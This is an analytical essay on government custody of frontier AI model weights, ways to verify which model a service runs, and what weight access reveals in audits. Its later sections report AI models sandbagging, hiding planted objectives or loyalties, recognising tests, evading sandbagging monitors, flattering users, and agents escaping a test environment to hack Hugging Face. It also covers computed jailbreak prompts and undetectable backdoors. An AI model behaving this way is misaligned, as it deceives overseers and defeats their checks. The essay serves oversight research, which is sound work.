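No government is publicly known to collect the weights of frontier models routinely for oversight. China's filing regime does not require developers to submit weights, the European Commission has powers of access, and CAISI and the UK institute test models under agreements. Governments can get copies for other reasons, including by downloading open weights. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for research by scientists at three Energy Department laboratories. The government is a customer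 under that agreement.

### The dispute over trading code

American officials have tried before to gain access to an industry's most valuable software. Many firms trade futures with algorithms that can place orders in a fraction of a second, and a faulty one can disrupt a market before anyone intervenes. In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, proposed Regulation AT. The rule would have required firms to keep their trading source code in a repository, with a record of every change, and to make it available for inspection like ordinary business records. Officials from the CFTC or the Justice Department could have examined the code without a subpoena, a legal demand that the recipient can contest in court.

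Trading firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret and that copies in government hands could leak. They also pointed out that the CFTC could already subpoena code when it had a reason to. CFTC commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo sided with the firms, arguing that the subpoena process protected owners from unjustified seizure of their property and that the proposal would remove this protection.

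The CFTC offered a compromise in November 2016. Firms would still have to preserve their code, but staff could see it only with a subpoena or after a vote of the commissioners. Giancarlo voted against this version too, and the CFTC never adopted it. In 2020 the agency withdrew the whole proposal in favour of broad principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing disruption by automated trading.

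AI developers could raise the same objections to S. 2938, with more force, because the CFTC wanted to inspect code that firms would keep, whereas the Energy Department could demand its own copy. But the case for government access is also stronger for AI. Exchanges record every order, so regulators can reconstruct much of a market disruption without seeing anyone's code, while no outside body keeps a comparable record of what an AI model did. The harm that legislators fear from AI is also much worse than a disruption of the futures market.

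The dispute also seems to have been as much about how the government would get the code as about the code itself. The 2016 version separated the duty to preserve material from the power to inspect it, and inspection required a decision by named officials. That version still failed, but the same separation could answer some of the arguments for giving a government custody of weights.

### Custody compared with access

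The main argument for custody is that an authority with its own copy does not depend on the developer. A company that provides access can shorten the test period, withhold useful tools or end the arrangement. If officials test the model on the company's servers, the company may also be able to read their questions, which is a problem when the questions concern nuclear weapons or a newly discovered way of attacking power stations. With a copy on its own machines, the authority could test in secret and repeat the tests whenever it learned of a new danger.

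In a letter to the Senate criticising voluntary access, a coalition of advocacy groups argued that companies' transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, but not for the weights. A law can remove much of a developer's discretion without transferring the weights by fixing the length of a test, listing the tools that examiners must receive and punishing refusal, as the EU's Act does in part.

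It is harder for a law to keep the government's test questions secret, because officials would have to trust that nobody at the company was reading them. For classified tests, the developer could instead lend the authority a copy of the model to run in a government facility and delete on a fixed date. The government would still need strong security, but keeping copies for a few weeks rather than for years would leave it with fewer to protect and less opportunity to use them for other purposes.

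Custody also leaves the authority partly dependent on the developer. The authority would have to check that the developer had supplied the right files. It would also need the developer's help when the software failed to run, and a new copy each time the developer changed the model.

Custody also helps after an accident. As in the earlier example of the chatbot's medical advice, a copy taken before release would survive even if the developer had since replaced the model and deleted the old version.

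The developer could preserve that evidence itself. A law could require it to keep every released version for several years, along with the prompts, filters and settings used at the time, and to give the authority a cryptographic hash of each file on the day of release. If investigators later obtained an order to examine a version, they could compare its hash with the one on record to detect any alteration. Storing the files is cheap, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

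Such a duty would cover more of what investigators need than the copy S. 5061 would give the NSA. That copy would date from at least three weeks before release and would not include later changes or users' conversations, both of which the developer's own records could include.

The duty would fail if a developer destroyed the files, because nobody can rebuild a file from its hash. A company facing ruinous lawsuits might rather pay a fine for losing records than let them be used as evidence, and a bankrupt company might stop paying for storage. A copy outside the company would be useful in these cases, but a government would not need to hold it. An independent custodian could keep it sealed until a court ordered its release, and the agency that tests models could continue to rely on access to them.

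## Checking that the model in use is the model on file

A registry entry, a sealed deposit or a hash filed on release day helps investigators only if it matches the model that users were getting. A developer could serve a compressed copy to save money, or switch to a newer model, and users would see only the text it returned. Regulators have faced this problem with slot machines, voting systems and telecoms equipment, and researchers have developed several ways to check an AI service.

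### What a hash can prove

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, or 64 characters. A developer commits to a model by sending the authority the hash of its weight file. The hash does not reveal the weights, and the developer cannot feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so it cannot later pass off a less dangerous model as the original.

Short files need more care, because an outsider could guess the contents of a short file such as a system prompt, hash the guess and look for a match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this. A developer can also split the weights into blocks, hash each block, and hash the results together in pairs until one hash remains. The developer can later reveal one block and prove that it belongs to the committed file, while keeping the rest secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*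 (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes commitments like this as a building block for proofs about a model's answers.

A hash shows whether two files differ, but not by how much. Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, rewrites almost the whole file, so the hashes no longer match, but the model may behave almost as before. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several models and their 8-bit copies on the same benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent and its 8-bit copy 77.8 per cent. Classifiers the researchers trained to tell the two kinds of output apart were right about half the time, no better than chance.

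After a single step of fine-tuning, the model in use no longer matches the model on file. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) gently fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data (42 steps), they could detect the change in the model's answers more than half the time, even when they had fine-tuned it on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia articles.

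A mismatch could therefore mean harmless compression or a model without its safeguards. An authority could avoid many false alarms by asking for the hash of every compressed version the developer serves. A mismatch would then at least point to an undeclared version. Even if the hashes matched, officials would need to know which file the developer's servers were running.

### Slot machines, voting systems and Huawei

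Gambling regulators can inspect a slot machine's software directly because it is physically present in the casino. Typically, a laboratory tests the software before casinos may use it, and the regulator records a hash of the approved version. An inspector can then choose a machine on the casino floor, compute the hash of its installed software and compare it with the one on record. The casino doesn't know in advance which machine the inspector will choose.

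American election officials also control how voting software is made. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *How Does a Voting System Get Certified by the EAC?* describes a "trusted build", in which a laboratory rebuilds a voting system's software in a controlled environment. The manufacturer supplies tools that let local officials confirm that their machines run the certified version. The Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) requires the laboratory to deposit the source code, its file signatures, the finished program and a description of the build environment.

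A tampered build tool could insert something into the program that was not in the source code. VotingWorks' *Hash/Checksum Verification of Dependencies* describes how one manufacturer checks every outside tool it builds with against a known hash or signature. The federal programme is voluntary for manufacturers, but those that join must follow its procedures.

Britain had source code for Huawei's telecoms equipment but could not reliably link that code to the equipment. Huawei owned the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, and an oversight board reported on the centre's work to the UK's National Security Adviser. In March 2019, the board's fifth annual report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019).

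The board could not properly verify that the source code Huawei supplied for review was the code running on its equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*. The same hardware could also run different software versions in different parts of a network. Huawei could in principle have shown reviewers a clean version and installed another, although the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found.

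The difficulty came from compiling, because two builds of the same source code can produce different files if, for example, the compiler records the time or the engineers use different versions of it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted Huawei to make its builds repeatable so that the evaluation centre could compile the code itself and compare the result with the installed program, as Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* explains. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported progress on repeatable builds during 2020, but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

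Model weights avoid much of the compiling problem because a server can load the deposited file directly. But access is harder, because a frontier model runs in a data centre that its developer controls, whereas British telecoms companies had Huawei's equipment in their own networks. An inspector could visit and hash a file on a disk, but would also have to establish that the servers used that file for every customer and kept using it after the visit.

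### Comparing answers

An auditor who cannot reach the servers can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy. Exact comparison doesn't work, because models choose their words partly at random. Gao and colleagues compare many answers statistically instead:

1. They choose a set of prompts. In their main experiments these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles, which the model had to continue.
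2. They collect 250 continuations from the service and 250 from the trusted copy, an average of 10 per prompt, with at most 50 tokens in each.
3. They take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. They check whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as closely as answers from a single source do.

The last step uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

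D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service)

Here S is the average similarity of two answers. If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D close to zero. If two answers from the reference share 12 tokens on average, two from the service also share 12, but a reference answer and a service answer share only 9, then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

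A gap of 6 might still be due to chance. To check, Gao and colleagues repeatedly draw two sets of answers from the trusted copy and calculate D each time. They raise an alarm if the service's D is larger than 95 per cent of these values, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5 per cent. With 250 answers from each source, the test detected quantised and watermarked models in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. (A watermarked model leaves a hidden statistical pattern in its text.) The test was much worse at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones.

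In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to nine companies that sold access to four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Of the 31 endpoints they tested (each being one model offered by one company), 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's weights. The false alarm rate was 1 per cent, so chance would explain only about 0.3 endpoints. Some endpoints' answers differed from the published model's as much as those of another company's model would. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

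The test could not show why the endpoints differed. A company might have compressed the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the software that picks words. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

For a closed model, an auditor has no public copy to use as a reference. A deposit would provide one, but Gao and colleagues point out that the reference can also be the same service at an earlier date. Government testers could save a few hundred answers during a pre-release evaluation and compare them with answers from the public service a month later. They would have to use the same settings both times, but they wouldn't need the weights.

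The method has trouble detecting a service that uses the wrong model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of answers from a compressed copy and the rest from the original, the detection rate fell to about 5 per cent, the same as the false alarm rate. For smaller models, they usually failed to detect compression even when every answer came from the compressed copy, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues reported. A dishonest provider might also recognise a well-known test and use the right model to answer it, so auditors would do better to use unpublished prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

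*AgentProv* (2026) found that an honest provider can fail such tests because its own system prompt changes the model's text enough to look like a substitution. The paper instead compares which tools models choose to use in set situations, and this method distinguished all 630 pairs of models tried. But *CertClaim* (2026) warns that changing the system prompt or sampling settings may alter these choices too.

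*API-TAIL* (2026) explains that a company may legitimately run the right model in several ways, so auditors who check against only one of them will mistake a deployment choice for substitution. Gao and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting a match with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights. A registry entry could allow for it more fully by listing every configuration the developer is allowed to use.

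Passing the test is also limited evidence that the right model is in use. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that a pass applies only to the answers tested and does not certify that the reseller serves the model faithfully.

### Replaying an answer

An auditor who has the weights can learn much more from each answer. The software that picks each word generates its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. An auditor who also knows the full input, the sampling settings and the seed can therefore work out which word should have come next at every point.

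Small numerical differences prevent an exact match. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which engineers gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times, with no randomness in the choice of words, and got 80 different answers.

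Karvonen and colleagues' method tolerates this noise. The auditor feeds the finished answer through the trusted copy, which is faster than generating it again, and compares each token with the one the copy would have picked. More than 98 per cent usually match. Where they differ, the auditor calculates

gap = score of the expected token − score of the token served

where each score combines the model's preference for a token with the random number drawn for it. Rounding errors usually produce small gaps, because they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. A different model produces larger ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest runs on various chips.

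The researchers tested this on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, and concentrated on thresholds that wrongly flag no more than 1 per cent of honest batches. They detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text. Subtler changes, such as compressing only the model's working memory of the conversation, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Their standard measure could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness in the noisiest model when the comparison included honest runs from different types of chip.

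A second version of the method needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but the provider must record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. The fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could produce the text another way and then run it through the right model to obtain valid fingerprints. Doing so would save the provider little money, but an authority worried about safety would care who or what wrote the answer.

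Engineers can also remove the noise at its source. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have adopted methods that make repeated runs identical. *MarginGate* (2026) achieves this for Llama 3.1 8B by rechecking only the steps where the leading words are nearly tied, which are about 19 per cent of all steps. This result applies only when the model always picks the most likely word. If both sides use the same chips and software, an auditor can then rerun the model and look for an exact match.

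Outsiders cannot use these methods on a closed model because they lack the weights. An authority or custodian that holds a deposited copy could use them if the developer also supplied its hidden prompts, sampling settings and seeds. It could check its own conversations with the service or ask for a random sample of other users' conversations, though using other people's conversations would raise a privacy problem.

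### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation relies on a processor that contains a secret key its manufacturer can vouch for. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software, which can then hash the weights as it loads them. The processor signs these hashes with its key, and the user's computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those on file. The protected software must also hold the key that secures the user's connection. Otherwise, the provider could show a valid attestation from one machine and answer the user from another.

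This protection slows the service only slightly when it handles many requests at once. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3 per cent. With a single request, it fell by about 15 per cent. These figures may not apply to a frontier model, which runs across many chips that must also protect the data passing between them.

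Users must trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's word. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this includes trusting the manufacturer's master keys, built-in software and defences against physical snooping. Song adds that the approach depends on particular chips and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Approved software can still be unsafe, as Siddique warned of the Weight Custody Manifest. Cai and colleagues call for open-source software, which outsiders can examine, and a trusted way to distribute the approved hashes. A public registry could distribute them.

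### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. Mathematically, it shows that a statement is true while hiding the data that makes it true. Here the statement is that the committed weights, given this input, produce this output. It works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It answers a request and records the intermediate results of the calculation.
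3. It computes a proof that these results follow from the input and the committed weights.
4. The user checks the proof, usually in seconds or less, and confirms that the commitment is the one announced for that model.

The provider does almost all of the computation that a proof requires. Proof software has to express every calculation in a special kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips are not designed for, and it has to account for every intermediate result. The figures below come from Xia and colleagues, except those for the last two systems. Hardware and security levels differ between the figures, so they give only a rough comparison.

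| System | Model | Time to produce proofs |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, on one A100 chip |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 21.8 seconds for one run, on a server without AI chips |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute, on a server without AI chips |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | 110 tokens a second, on one H100 chip |
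| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) | 450 seconds for one proof with 153 spot checks, on one workstation chip |

Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. The speed reported in Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) is about 43 times that of zkLLM per token, on Maverick, a model with 30 times as many parameters as the one zkLLM was run on. Part of the gain comes from a newer chip, and Maverick uses only some of its parameters for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

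Proving every answer would still be very slow. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a text as an ordinary system takes to pass it through the model once. An authority could ask for proofs of a random sample instead. Proving one answer in a thousand would take about 7 to 9 per cent as long as passing all the text through the model. The provider would have to commit to its answers before learning which ones the authority had picked.

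If a fraction f of answers came from the wrong model and the authority demanded proofs for n of them, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a provider substitutes another model for 1 per cent of answers, requesting proofs for 300 randomly chosen answers has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one substitution. These checks detect occasional substitution much better than statistical comparison does, because a provider cannot produce a valid proof for a substituted answer.

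Song mainly objects that FlashProve proves a whole-number version of the model, which can differ slightly from the one customers use, so an honest provider might be unable to prove a genuine answer. FlashProve-Next works with the model as it actually runs and checks randomly chosen pieces of the calculation, but its guarantee is looser. By default it tolerates errors in just under half of the computation, or just under half of the words.

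If half of the computation is wrong, one random check misses the problem with probability 1/2, and 105 checks all miss it with probability 2^-105. Song assumes that a cheat can try 2^64 times, which leaves a chance of about 2^-41, or one in two trillion, that at least one attempt succeeds. Lowering the tolerated share of wrong computation from half to 10 per cent would take 691 checks instead of 105 in each of three categories, and the proof would require about 6.6 times as much work.

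Faster methods than zkLLM protect the weights less well. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token, partly because of better hardware, but it does not yet hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the time for a 7-billion-parameter model from zkLLM's 388 seconds to a few milliseconds, but its proofs reveal some of the weights. Its security also depends on an assumption about how internal calculations differ between models, rather than on standard cryptography.

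### What a match leaves out

A service can pass all of these checks and still behave badly. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the software from choosing the most likely words. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters, and the bug went undetected for weeks. The fault was in the software that ran the model, so a hash of the weights would not have revealed it. The same paper reports that when some companies served Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the model's tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to that of a reference version.

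**System prompts and tools.** A developer can commit to its system prompt as well as its weights, and FlashProve-Next covers hidden prompts this way. Tools are harder to cover, because Song's proofs do not show that a web page or database returned true information. The proofs cover other models in the service, such as safety classifiers, only if the developer commits to those separately. A developer could therefore prove that the right model wrote an answer without proving that the usual filter had screened it.

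Many services route each request to one of several models, depending on the request's difficulty or on demand. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) studies gateways that resell many companies' models through a single connection, and cites measurements of silent downgrades and switches between models. Proving which model produced one answer doesn't show which model will produce the next. An authority would need a registry entry for every model in the service and for the rule that chooses between them. Its random sample would also have to include requests from different kinds of customer and times of day.

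When a developer uses a model internally before release, outsiders receive no answers to compare. Attestation and proofs would in principle work on internal machines, but only for the machines and answers the developer chose to include. Officials would need another way to find out about the rest, such as inspections or reports from staff.

Voting systems change slowly enough for the Election Assistance Commission to process updates, including security patches, as formal change orders. AI services change much faster. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, and began withdrawing the update three days later. A registry with entries every six months would probably have no record of that version.

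Recording every change would take little storage. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a developer that changed its weights, prompts or settings 100 times a day would add about 1.2 megabytes of hashes a year. The authority would know when something had changed but not whether the change mattered, since correcting a spelling in a prompt and replacing the model both produce a new hash. Officials could rerun their saved prompts after every change to the weights and a random selection of other changes, and ask the developer to explain any large difference in the answers.

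## What examining the weights can show about safety

An authority can't determine from reading the weights file whether a frontier model is safe, even if it has the true weights, everything it needs to run them, and confirmation that customers are using the same version.

### Numbers without labels

A weight file consists of numbers that were all adjusted together during training. An official who wanted to know whether the model could design a toxin would find no entry for toxins in the file, nor any rule about when to refuse. Reviewers of a payments program, by contrast, can look for the line of source code that calculates interest, which a programmer wrote for that purpose, probably with helpful variable names.

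The we​ights file shows the number of parameters and the shape of the model's layers. To learn much more, officials have to run the model and study its answers or its activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing each word. Activations are also hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool, split them into simpler patterns that researchers can try to label, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that trained researchers still have to interpret the results carefully.

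Anthropic's newer tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two extra copies of the model:

1. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
2. The other copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies for a close reconstruction, which encourages informative descriptions.

The tool's descriptions of activations can be wrong. In one case the tool reported a phrase about a white jacket that did not appear in the conversation. Researchers can catch such mistakes by rereading the text, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's reasoning. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on every token of a long transcript is impractical.

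### Tests that need more than a chat window

In January 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little more than send prompts and read answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this was too little, and described what auditors could do with deeper access.

With the weights, officials can test a model without the filters around it, much as Chinese officials do through their second test account. They can also search more efficiently for prompts that defeat the safeguards. They can do this by calculating gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the answer, whereas a tester without the weights mostly has to guess at wordings. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most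 effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that researchers had computed on open models and then tried on the closed ones.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards and thereby reveal abilities that are normally hidden. An authority can fine-tune its own copy to learn what the model would do for someone who had stolen the weights.

A model's activations can sometimes provide better evidence than its answers. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. If a classifier can't predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. A large set of even-handed answers would be weaker evidence, because the model might still pander in a situation the auditor hadn't tried.

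After an incident, officials with a stored copy of the model could change one detail of the prompt at a time to find what triggered the behaviour. Three outside investigators could not do this in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), they could not query the main model involved.

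METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructed how about 700 agents came to join the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unauthorised message board. A weight file contains no such history. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) points out that a business running another company's model will usually have logs, prompts and records of tool use, whereas an outside regulator typically starts with only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour.

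Most of these tests also don't require the authority to have its own copy of the model. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, auditors with a sufficiently flexible interface could do everything that someone with the weights could, except copy the model.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more favourable view of black-box access. It treats such access as the necessary minimum, because a system's answers show how it behaves in practice and because stronger access carries more risks. It does not settle when an auditor needs more access. Researchers have since tested this question by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it.

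Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these "auditing games" in 2025. One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. The aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips, and the auditors had to find the single aim behind them. Depending on their access, they could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

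*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The fourth could use the model only through an interface and had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes the other teams' success largely to samples of the training data.

Anthropic later helped to separate the two by repeating the game without the training data. An auditor with sparse autoencoders or other existing interpretability tools found the motive less than 3 per cent of the time. Using the tool that describes activations in sentences raised this to 12 to 15 per cent, so the auditor still usually failed even with access to the model's activations.

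Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour one politician's interests in narrow circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Auditors who did not know which politician was involved failed to find the loyalty with any of five prompting methods. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could pick out the planted examples, though its precision fell as they became a smaller share of the data.

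Both experiments involve deliberately planted objectives. Anthropic cautions that in a real case the harmful examples might be extremely rare, or no particular data might be responsible. Training records would then be much less useful.

### Hidden ability

A model might also do badly on a dangerous task because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether experts could detect this. The UK AI Security Institute ran the study with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

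One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had distracting quirks, such as a fondness for double negatives. A second team had the weights and had to identify the sandbaggers. At first, this team could study the models' answers and activations but could not train the models. It judged only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models.

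Once the team could train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still judged only two of the five correctly. Fine-tuning on the task itself worked best, and a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

An authority that mainly wants to know what a model can do may not need proof that the model was hiding an ability. If a little training lets the model complete a dangerous task, the ability matters either way. But officials would have to know which ability to look for, because training on other tasks did not work. They would also need a correct demonstration of the task, which could be hard to produce if the task is beyond their own experts. Taylor and colleagues add that abilities might be harder to bring out in models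 that hold back for reasons of their own than in models that respond to a password.

### The mixed results of 2026

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They gave an AI agent different tools and let it make ten guesses about each model. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time.

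The most successful tools changed only how the agent prompted the model. One made the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, and another made it write the user's side of the conversation. With a helper model generating many such prompts, the success rates were 58.0 and 53.2 per cent. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some of the easier models, but they made the agent slightly worse on average with the models most strongly trained against confession. One tool that adjusted activations to encourage honesty led models to confess to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

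These results don't mean that a public chat window is enough. Chat services put messages into a fixed format, so a normal user can't make the model continue raw text or write the user's messages. Someone with the weights can do both, as can an examiner whose interface allows it.

*Pando* (2026) helps explain why access to a model's internals sometimes adds little. The study trained small models to follow secret decision rules. When a model explained its decisions truthfully, questioning it worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When explanations were missing or false, some white-box tools did better. An auditor will seldom know beforehand whether a model's explanations are true, which is a reason to let auditors both question the model and examine its internals.

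Goyal and colleagues found a clearer benefit for detecting lies. They trained detectors on four open language models and scored each by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no activations, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Each further layer added almost nothing. A developer could supply one layer's activations through an interface without handing over the weights.

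The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. Those with the most data and the fullest access averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. An authority could therefore test a detector, find it nearly perfect, and still miss many of the lies it needed to catch.

Goyal and colleagues also studied a dishonest developer that answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different one. In this experiment on small classifiers, auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, while those who saw internal calculations could detect some of the substitutions. When the auditors measured whether a classifier treated two groups differently, asking more questions helped more than seeing its internal calculations.

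These success rates depend partly on how researchers made the test models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* by another method while keeping the same secret rules. The original models had lost some of their general ability, and one white-box tool improved most on those that regained the most ability after retraining. Damaged test models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than behaviour that develops naturally, so the published rates could be too low or too high for real frontier models.

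### How much a clean test proves

Suppose officials put 3,000 dangerous requests to a model and it handles every one safely. If it fails at a rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^3,000. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with that result satisfies

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000), or about 0.001. The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 0.1 per cent. Over a billion similar uses, that would mean up to a million failures.

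The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials without a failure. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million takes about 3 million such trials, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Officials who have the weights can run large numbers of tests more easily because the developer can't restrict how many requests they send. They can also use gradients to search for failures directly instead of waiting for one to turn up.

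The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase, 3 billion tests without the phrase will not reveal the problem. Casper and colleagues note more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave. A thorough understanding of the model's internal calculations could in principle support a stronger claim, but researchers have achieved this only for simple tasks. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a proof that, for one simple type of model and under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone can plant a behaviour that no efficient inspection will detect, even with access to every weight and the training data.

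Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's tool found signs of such recognition in 16 per cent of tests that gave Claude a chance to take destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in a sample of real conversations.

These figures make test results a less reliable guide to ordinary use, but they do not show that Claude was deceiving its testers, since a model that notices a test might still behave the same way elsewhere. Officials with access to activations could look for signs that a model recognized a test and give less weight to the affected results, though the tool can make mistakes. Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites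 OpenAI's finding that its Astra model, when prompted to underperform, could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging.

### Staff, hardware, time and records

The sandbagging study gives some idea of how much work this takes. A team of three or four specialists, who had prepared many of their methods in advance, had 240 person-hours to examine five models, or 48 per model. That is two 40-hour weeks for three people. The team still got most of its answers wrong, even though the sandbagging models were versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, much smaller than the trillion-parameter example used earlier.

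METR's investigation at OpenAI was larger but also brief. Three people spent six days on site, after planning for two. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, although the agents were often unreliable. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. The same sum would rent the 32 chips in the escrow example for nearly six months, so investigating a model can cost far more than keeping it running.

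Fine-tuning a model needs more hardware than running it. Training every parameter commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, compared with 2 bytes to store it. A trillion parameters would therefore need 16 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 200 H100 chips and leave no room for the training text. Training a small adapter takes much less memory, and many of the experiments above used adapters.

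An agency would also need the developer's training code and settings. Casper and colleagues note that developers often spend weeks or months finding settings that work. An agency that had to repeat that search could use up its whole review period. Records of training data, changes to the model and internal tests would help it decide where to look. Evidence from auditing games suggests that officials would have a much better chance of finding a hidden objective under S. 2938, which covers training data, than under S. 5061, which does not.

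Qualified assessors may be the scarcest resource. Charnock and colleagues say that relatively few organisations are qualified to assess developers from the inside, and that this work would take staff away from other evaluations. By comparison, Casper and colleagues report that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Nuclear inspectors also have established methods, whereas AI auditors are still learning which of their tools work.

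### Working on the developer's premises

An authority could avoid storing weights by sending examiners to the developer, which Charnock and colleagues call an embedded assessment. Examiners get access similar to an employee's, usually on company computers, and can interview staff and ask for more evidence when something looks wrong.

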